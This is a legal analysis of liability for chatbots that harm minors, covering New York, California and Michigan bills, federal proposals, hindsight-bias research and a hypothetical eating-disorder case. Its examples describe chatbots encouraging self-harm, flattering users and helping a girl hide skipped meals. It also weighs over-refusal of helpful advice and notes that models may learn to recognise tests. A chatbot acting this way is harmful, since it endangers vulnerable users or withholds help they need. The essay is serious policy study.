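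Under the January version, a court would also have presumed that a chatbot caused or contributed to a user's injury if the user harmed himself after the chatbot encouraged him to. The company could have tried to prove otherwise. This presumption would have greatly helped families like the Raines, for whom causation may be the hardest thing to prove. But it was removed in the next version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), and was not restored in the version that passed, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

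| Provision | As introduced | First amended version | Version passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features judged "at any point" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flattery | Banned if put above the user's safety | Banned | Banned |
| Calling itself "I" | Banned | Not listed | Not listed |
| Who may sue | Injured people and the attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Presumed causation in some self-harm cases | Yes | No | No |

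The New York Assembly passed the bill unanimously in early June, days after the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it "as passed". She signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026).

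#### How strict the New York test is

The final text contains no exception for unforeseeable outputs and no defence of reasonable care. An operator could argue that the law prohibits "design features", and that a rare reply it trained the model to avoid is not a feature. That reading suits memory or a flattering manner, which companies choose, but it would leave the ban on outputs that promote or facilitate suicide with almost no effect, because hardly any company would design a chatbot to produce them. The words "at any point" also suggest that one output may be enough to break the law.

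Loesel's argument from probability, which assumed an unlikely reading of AB 1064, is therefore much stronger against New York's law. If a chatbot sent minors in New York a million replies a day and gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000, the rate OpenAI measured in March 2026, it would give such help 37 times a day. At the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, the operator could owe $925,000 a day if each of those replies counted as a violation. However, the law does not define a violation, and the attorney general can issue regulations and choose which cases to bring.

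Flattery is a bigger practical problem because it isn't rare. A chatbot that responds to a child's algebra question with "Great question!" might break the rule. CCIA (2026) complained to the legislature on 4 June that vague terms would keep companies from knowing in advance whether they comply. Its letter quoted the narrower January wording on flattery, so the objection applies more strongly to the text that passed. CCIA also noted that a ban on encouraging children "to self-isolate" could cover basic public health warnings. A judge would probably not penalize an operator whose chatbot told a child with measles to stay at home, but a cautious operator might still block the advice.

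The limit on memory could make some children less safe. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Sewell Setzer's last messages were alarming mainly because of what he had written before, and a chatbot that followed this rule could not connect the two. California's definition of persistent memory makes an exception for information needed to ensure the child's safety. New York's law does not, though an operator might argue that a separate monitoring system is not a feature of the chatbot and so falls outside the limit.

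#### Who has to check ages, and who supported the law

The Business Council, a New York business group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Legislators later exempted chatbots for research and technical assistance, but only those that cannot respond on other topics. General-purpose assistants do not qualify, so their operators must switch off the listed features for minors or keep minors out.

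The council also saw a contradiction between the bill's age checks and its use of "actual knowledge". In the final text, a user is a "covered minor" only if the operator actually knows the user's age, yet the operator must check ages before offering the listed features to anyone. The two rules can work together, because an operator breaks the law by skipping the check, even if the user is an adult, but not by wrongly classifying a 15-year-old as an adult after using an approved method.

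Supporters wanted a list of banned conduct. According to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the sponsors wrote the bill with the state's attorney general, whose office will enforce it. The group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called it the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, described the categories of banned conduct as broadly worded and somewhat undefined. Both assessments can be right, because vague wording lets the attorney general reach more conduct but also makes it harder for a company to know what to change.

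### Michigan's copy of AB 1064

Senator Dayna Polehanki introduced Michigan's SB 760 in December 2025 under the same name as AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. BillTrack50's *MI SB0760* (2025) summarises the introduced version as a ban on offering minors a chatbot that could encourage self-harm, engage in sexually explicit interactions or do several other things on California's list. That version had the same $25,000 penalty as AB 1064.

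NetChoice (2026) testified against the bill in March, saying that the bill created "in effect, a strict liability standard". The objection concerned users' ages rather than whether a language model can avoid harmful outputs, because from 2027 an operator could be liable without knowing that a user was a minor. NetChoice also warned that the bill's right to sue for punitive damages, combined with unclear definitions, would drive AI companies out of Michigan.

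The Senate adopted a substitute in March and passed it by 20 votes to 17 on 29 April, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 Senate Bill 760* (2025). The substitute appears to have moved away from California's model. LegiPlex's *Michigan Senate Bill SB0760* (2025) describes a bill about "advanced chatbots", the term New York's drafters first used. Under the bill as described, an operator needs parental consent before using a minor's data for training or for companionship features. LegiPlex's summary does not mention foreseeable capability, which suggests that senators dropped the phrase, but the summary is weak evidence of the bill's exact wording.

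The bill went to a House committee. On 16 October, parents and legislators were still pressing the House to pass a package on chatbots and addictive social media feeds (Dwyer, 2026, *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds*). Bills the House has not passed by the end of Michigan's 2025–2026 session will lapse.

### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted on its own

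California's AB 316 affects all kinds of AI claims, not only those about children. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

In the example of the boy with diabetes, the operator could not escape liability by arguing that the model autonomously generated the advice to throw away his insulin. It could still argue that it had replayed a million real conversations and found nothing similar, that no researcher had reported such a reply, and that no affordable safeguard would have caught it. It could also argue that he would have stopped taking his insulin anyway.

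AB 316 therefore stops a company from treating its own model as an independent person whose act is a superseding cause. It does not make every output foreseeable, and the plaintiff must still prove a breach of duty or a defect. The randomness of a model's outputs is not a defense by itself, but a very low failure rate may help the company prove that it took reasonable care.

### Two federal proposals

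Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. It is unrelated to California's LEAD for Kids Act, despite the similar name.

For design claims, the bill largely follows section 2(b) of the third Restatement, so the plaintiff must generally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If Congress passed the bill, OpenAI could no longer defeat a federal design claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. A plaintiff like Mark Walters, who offered no evidence of a better design, would still lose. The bill would also cover developers that do not operate a chatbot themselves. AB 1064, Adam's Law and New York's final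 text place no duties on those developers.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, might move further from foreseeability. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Unintended actions can include ones a developer foresees, as OpenAI foresees some unsafe replies, and ones it does not. If the final wording covered all of them, a developer could be liable even for actions no test would have revealed. The limit to third parties would probably exclude a user like Adam Raine. The draft might not help victims of attacks by chatbot users either, since it is unclear whether advising an attacker would count as an action by the model.

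## Whether a harmful output proves that it was foreseeable

Foreseeability would not matter if developers had to pay even for harms that no test could reveal, but under most current rules, a judge or jury must decide after the harm has happened what the developer should have anticipated. Loesel's last objection to AB 1064 was that any bad output would become proof that the developer should have foreseen it. Neither the bill nor negligence law contains such a rule, but jurors might still reason this way.

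### What one output proves

A harmful output proves that the model could produce it, but not that the developer could have known this beforehand or that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution.

The output may still be some evidence of carelessness. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) argues that an outcome is evidence of carelessness to the extent that careless conduct produces it more often than careful conduct does. A surgical team that leaves a sponge inside a patient has almost certainly been careless, because careful teams hardly ever do this. A heart attack after surgery may be worse for the patient but is much weaker evidence, because patients of careful surgeons have heart attacks too.

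For a chatbot, the strength of this evidence depends on how many conversations the service handles. Suppose a careful developer's model encourages self-harm in one conversation in 10 million, and a careless developer's model in one in 100,000. In an app that has handled 1,000 conversations, the chance of at least one such output is about 1 in 10,000 for the careful developer and 1 in 100 for the careless one, so a failure is about 100 times as likely if the developer was careless. But a service with 100 million conversations a day will almost certainly produce such an output every day in either case, so the fact that it has produced one is almost no evidence of whether its developer was careful. The number of failures is much better evidence, because the careful developer should expect 10 a day and the careless one 1,000.

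Wittlin observes that careless drivers are much more common among those who collided while changing lanes than among everyone who changed lanes. It is fair to infer carelessness from one driver's collision, because a single driver rarely hits anyone. A large developer is more like a bus company with thousands of drivers, which will have some collisions however well it trains them.

An outcome also cannot establish whether a precaution was worth its cost. Wittlin compares a $1 million treatment with a 25% chance of saving a dying patient to a $50,000 treatment with a 15% chance. A court cannot determine which treatment was the better choice from whether the patient survives. Under Learned Hand's formula, a harmful output may help a jury estimate the probability of harm, P, but the jury needs other evidence about the burden of precautions, B.

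Jurors have a better reason to consider the outcome when the company knows more about the risk than it has disclosed. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) distinguishes bias from this rational use of outcomes to judge what someone else knew or should have known. A chatbot company can read conversations that outsiders cannot, so if it withholds its records, an accident is some evidence of what they contain. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023) describes a debate in which opponents of such evidence emphasise hindsight bias, while supporters think jurors properly update their estimate of fault. Both sides could be right, since jurors may give relevant evidence too much weight.

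### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgment

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true. In one version of the experiment, students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result.

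Fischhoff found a rise in all 24 comparisons of this kind, averaging 10.8 percentage points. The effect on the odds was greatest for outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand, which is worrying for a developer whose model fails very rarely. However, even the least likely outcome had seemed 6% likely, so the experiments do not establish how people judge a one-in-ten-million event.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to replicate this work, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect. One of the failed replications, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. But Wittlin also cites two reviews of hindsight bias, covering 122 and 95 studies, and the first concluded that it occurs under some conditions. The bias is probably real, though not universal.

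Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested for hindsight bias in a negligence claim. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates evidence about a city that had built a drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so under Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a flood exceeded 10%.

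Some students, acting as members of a planning committee, heard the evidence before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24%) would have hired the operator. Others, acting as jurors, heard nearly the same evidence after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one. A third group also acted as jurors, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, and 14 of 25 (56%) found the city liable.

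These results support Loesel's worry but not his claim that one bad output settles the matter, because more than 40% of the jurors cleared the city despite the flood. The experiment was also small, and unlike in a real trial, the students did not deliberate together and the judge did not tell them that the plaintiff had to prove its case. Kamin and Rachlinski add that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. The committee may therefore have underestimated the risk of a flood, as a company may underestimate the risks of a chatbot it is eager to launch.

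Professional judges are also prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Judges who knew the outcome were more likely to find negligence than those who did not. They also considered that particular harm more foreseeable, but not harm *in general*. This might suggest that courts can reduce the bias by asking about the kind of harm, as *Hughes v Lord Advocate* requires, instead of its details. But the researchers warn that the general question may have meant different things to the two groups.

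### What reduces hindsight bias

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In one scenario, a farmer spends money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood barriers. Participants who read that a flood had killed three people judged her more negligent than those who read that no flood came. When a separate group saw both endings side by side, about four in five rated her negligence the same in each. Most people apparently agree that the ending should not matter, but it influences them when they see only one. The best remedy so far is an independent estimate of the risk.

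Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the ending helped only a little, and describing the alternative ending helped more. Testimony from an expert witness that the chance of a flood had been 5% helped most. With that testimony, the difference in negligence ratings was no longer statistically significant, though over half of the participants still put the probability above 5%.

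A warning may also work if it comes early enough. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, warned half of 132 online participants about hindsight bias before they read the facts of a case. Those who were warned put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the rest. Everyone in the study knew the outcome, so it is unclear whether the warning corrected the bias or simply lowered estimates. Courts could also split a trial and have the jury decide negligence before it hears about the injury. Conklin doubts that this would work, because jurors know that people rarely sue unless something has gone wrong.

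These results make a measured failure rate valuable to a developer in court. If an expert can testify that the rate was one in ten million, the jury can reason from that rate and not only from the tragedy.

### Res ipsa loquitur

The law sometimes allows a jury to infer negligence from an accident. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not prove what anyone inside had done wrong. The judges allowed his claim because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under the third Restatement, which Wittlin quotes, a jury may infer negligence when that type of accident is usually due to carelessness by people in the defendant's position.

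California courts traditionally require three conditions. The accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, something in the defendant's exclusive control must have caused it, and the plaintiff's voluntary conduct must not have been responsible. If the plaintiff establishes all three, the defendant must produce evidence that it was careful.

A rare chatbot output will usually fail the first condition, because careful developers' models also produce harmful outputs and nobody has established how often. OpenAI has published failure rates for its own models, but a plaintiff would need comparable figures for several developers and a reliable way to tell which of them were careful. Courts can infer negligence from a sponge left inside a patient because experience has shown that this rarely happens when surgeons are careful, but they have no comparable experience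 with language models.

The inference is stronger for an output that any basic precaution would have prevented. Suppose a chatbot sold for children's homework produces explicit sexual content nearly every time a child asks about fractions. Careful developers do not release such products. But a plaintiff with this evidence hardly needs res ipsa loquitur, because she can point directly to the developer's failure to test the product.

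The control condition is easier to meet when one company builds the model and runs the chatbot on its own servers. When a separate operator adds instructions and filters, each company can blame the other. California relaxed the control condition in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder. The court let him use the inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious. A family that cannot inspect either company's systems could make a similar argument. That argument would be weaker if the operator had retrained a model with publicly downloadable weights, since the original developer no longer controlled it.

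The user's part in the harm varies much more than the passer-by's in *Byrne*, because every output depends partly on what the user typed. A child who asked a plain question did nothing to invite a dangerous reply, while someone who spent hours on a jailbreak clearly contributed to it. Long role-plays fall in between, since the user may have chosen the story but not how it ended. Unlike the warehouse accident, though, a chatbot conversation usually leaves a transcript. A jury can read what each side contributed, so it has less need to infer anything from the mere fact of an injury.

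### The malfunction doctrine

Product liability has a similar rule, often called the malfunction doctrine. Under section 3 of the third Restatement on products, a jury may infer a defect without proof of the specific one if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely due to other causes. If the brakes of a new car fail on the way home from the showroom, the buyer does not have to prove which part was faulty.

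This doctrine helps a chatbot user more than res ipsa loquitur does. Liability for a defect does not depend on carelessness, so she does not have to prove that models built by careful developers rarely fail this way. But the doctrine works best for products that differ from their design. A bottle that explodes is physically different from normal bottles, while a chatbot that harms one user runs the same software that worked well for everyone else.

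The user can answer that the doctrine concerns what a product is plainly meant to do, and that a homework helper has failed at this if it urges a child to hurt herself, whatever the cause. The company can reply that a known, very low error rate is part of the design, so the user should have to prove that a better design existed. American courts have not settled this question. The European Union's presumption for obvious malfunctions suits such a claim better because it does not require the user to classify the defect.

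### Evidence that can establish foreseeability

In most cases, then, a plaintiff will need evidence beyond the output itself. Five kinds are especially useful.

| Evidence | What it can help to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier complaints | The company had notice of this kind of output | Complaints may be vague or concern a different harm |
| Tests before release | The company saw the failure, or ran a test too small or badly aimed to find it | A clean test may have used conversations unlike the plaintiff's |
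| Conversation logs | How often the failure occurred in real use, and whether the company's software had flagged it | The company holds them, and they contain other users' private messages |
| Reproducibility with ordinary prompts | A simple test would have found the failure | The company may have changed or withdrawn the model |
| Competitors' results | A lower failure rate was achievable | Competitors may have different users or refuse more harmless requests |

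Reproducibility is probably the most useful evidence for a plaintiff who has no access to the company's records. Suppose her expert runs the conversation through the same model 1,000 times and gets a harmful reply 300 times. Anyone who had tried that conversation ten times before release would have had about a 97% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. If the expert instead gets no harmful replies in 10,000 attempts, the original output was probably a fluke, and the company has a good argument that testing would have missed it.

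A high failure rate for one exact conversation still does not prove that the company should have thought to try it. The expert should therefore vary the wording and use prompts that children commonly write. If the failure persists, the company cannot easily blame it on unusual wording.

A complaint that arrived after the injury cannot have put the company on notice before it. A test run after the injury can show what an earlier test would have found, but only if the expert has the version of the model that the plaintiff used. Plaintiffs should therefore ask early for an order to preserve that version.

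### Whether a duty to test punishes companies that look

Plaintiffs can use a company's own test results against it. In a California case about the Ford Pinto, they used Ford's crash tests to prove that the company had known the car's fuel tank was vulnerable. An appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages in 1981. A chatbot developer might conclude that it is legally safer not to test for harmful outputs.

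Some invented figures show when a company might be tempted not to test for a problem. Suppose it faces a possible $10 million claim. If it never tested, a jury has a 50% chance of finding it liable, so the expected cost is $5 million. If it found the problem and ignored it, the chance is 90% and the expected cost is $9 million. If it found and fixed the problem, the chance falls to 10%, and the expected cost is $1 million plus the cost of the test and the repair. Testing therefore saves money only if the test and the repair together cost less than $4 million. A company that expects them to cost more has a financial reason not to test.

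Negligence law responds by holding companies liable for what they should have known. If jurors treat the failure to run an ordinary test as careless in itself, the untested company's chance of losing might also rise to 90%. Its expected liability would then be the same as if it had tested and ignored a bad result, and testing followed by repair would be worthwhile at any cost up to $8 million.

This answer covers only the tests that a reasonable developer would run. A developer that ran an experiment nobody else had thought of and found a serious weakness could still be worse off than one that never tried, because no jury would blame a company for omitting such an experiment. Actual knowledge of a weakness can also lead to punitive damages, while an honest failure to test usually will not. But a good test can protect the company. It provides a measured risk, which was the most effective correction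 for hindsight bias in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, and it can prove that the company looked carefully and found nothing.

### A harmful reply in one conversation in ten million

A hypothetical case helps show how the legal standards differ. A 14-year-old girl tells a companion chatbot that she has skipped dinner three nights in a row. The chatbot praises her discipline and suggests ways to hide the skipped meals from her parents. She develops an eating disorder and needs hospital treatment. The chatbot encourages disordered eating in one of every ten million conversations with minors, and it has 20 million such conversations a month, so this happens twice a month on average. Before release, the company tested 100,000 conversations on all subjects and found nothing of this kind, but a test of that size had only about a 1% chance of finding it.

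A failure that occurs in one of every ten million conversations can be much more common among conversations on a particular topic. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 concerns food or weight and that all the failures occur in those. The failure rate among them is then one in 10,000, and a test of 30,000 such conversations would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

| Standard | Likely result | What decides it |
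|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, no possibility at all | Violation | The chatbot is able to give the reply |
| AB 1064, no reasonably expected occurrence in ordinary use | Probably a violation | The company should expect two cases a month, although none in any given conversation |
| AB 1064, nothing that competent testing would have revealed | Probably a violation | A test aimed at a harm on the bill's own list would have found the problem |
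| Negligence | Uncertain | Whether the company omitted a worthwhile precaution |
| Design defect, if the chatbot is a product | Uncertain | Under section 2(b), the girl must identify a better design; under *Barker*'s second test, the company must justify its own |
| Duty to take reasonable measures, as in Adam's Law | Uncertain | How good the company's measures were |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably liable, if the reply caused the illness | The reply looks like an obvious malfunction, and the danger was well known |

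The result under the testing reading could easily be different if the chatbot encouraged dieting at random in conversations on every subject. A focused test would not help then, and the company would need to test about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding the problem. It could argue that no competent tester would have run so many.

For a negligence claim, suppose each case causes $500,000 of harm on average, or $12 million a year in total. A filter that costs $2 million a year and prevents three-quarters of the cases would save $9 million, so a company without one has been careless. Now suppose the company already runs such a filter, and the rate with the filter in place is one in ten million. If the only further precaution is to refuse every conversation about food or weight, the chatbot would turn away 240,000 conversations a year, including those with children seeking help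 for an eating disorder. A jury could reasonably consider that burden too great. The girl's lawyers would look for a less drastic precaution, such as having trained staff review the conversations the filter rates as riskiest.

The girl received the same reply in both versions, and the failure rate was the same. Only the company's precautions differed, and the transcript would not show them. Buying the filter shows that the company also foresaw the risk in the second version, so foreseeability does not decide the negligence claim.

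Causation is a separate difficulty under every rule that compensates the girl. If she was already ill, the company will argue that the chatbot made no difference.

### Standards that scholars have proposed instead

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. Rules that depend on what a speaker knew or meant might therefore let companies avoid liability by replacing employees with software. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and hold their designers and users to objective standards such as reasonable care.

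When a language model makes a false accusation, Ayres and Balkin compare it to a defectively designed product instead of a careless journalist. Under their approach, developers would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful material, test thoroughly, keep their systems up to date and guard against foreseeable misuse. Even a public figure would not have to prove that the developer knew a statement was false. That would have removed one obstacle for Mark Walters, but he would still have lost because he had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless.

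They argue that the usual reason for protecting speakers, the risk of discouraging valuable speech, does not apply to software because software cannot be afraid. But its developer can be afraid of liability, and a company that is liable for any careless falsehood about a politician may train its model to stop discussing politicians. The proposal also keeps the word "foreseeable", so jurors would still have to judge in hindsight what the developer should have expected.

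In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can sometimes treat AI-generated conduct as intentional without giving AI systems legal personhood. They propose factors for deciding when to do so, drawing on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies. They then apply these factors to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. This approach might help families in states that make it hard to recover damages for a suicide caused by negligence alone. But evidence that a model pursued a goal does not establish that its developer expected it to, so a court would need a further reason to hold the developer responsible.

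*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, which concerns injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, makes a more modest proposal that keeps negligence. It argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they accepted the common excuse that the specific causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure. This agrees with *Hughes*, and courts would still face the same difficulty of deciding how broadly to describe the harm. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer had been careless.

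The law professor Gabriel Weil would go further and make developers strictly liable by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category that covers blasting with explosives. The company in the eating-disorder case would then pay for all the harm its chatbot caused, about $12 million a year without a filter. It would still buy the $2 million filter because it would save money, and no jury would have to decide whether the filter was reasonable. It would also have good reason to look for rare failures, since it would pay for them whether or not it knew about them.

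One objection is that the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities may not fit. Under the third Restatement, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common usage. That is hard to establish for a homework chatbot with millions of users. The more important objection is that a company liable for every failure may stop its chatbot from discussing suicide or eating disorders at all, even where the conversations do more good than harm. The company would pay for the harm but collect little of the benefit when the chatbot persuades a lonely teenager to see a doctor.

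Legislatures could instead offer a safe harbour, which protects a company that has carried out specified tests and documented them. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a similar defence to certain data-breach claims if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised standard. A safe harbour for chatbots would reduce hindsight bias, because jurors would decide whether the company ran the required tests, which is much easier to judge fairly after an injury than how likely the injury was. It would also reduce the temptation not to test, because the records would protect the company that made them.

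A company could pass the tests and still sell a harmful product. A requirement of 30,000 clean conversations on all subjects would have protected the company in the eating-disorder case, even though the same number of conversations about food would probably have exposed the problem. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring separate tests for each serious harm and by ending the protection once a company learns of a failure the tests missed. Someone would also have to keep revising the tests, because models may learn to recognise them and children will use chatbots in ways nobody planned for.
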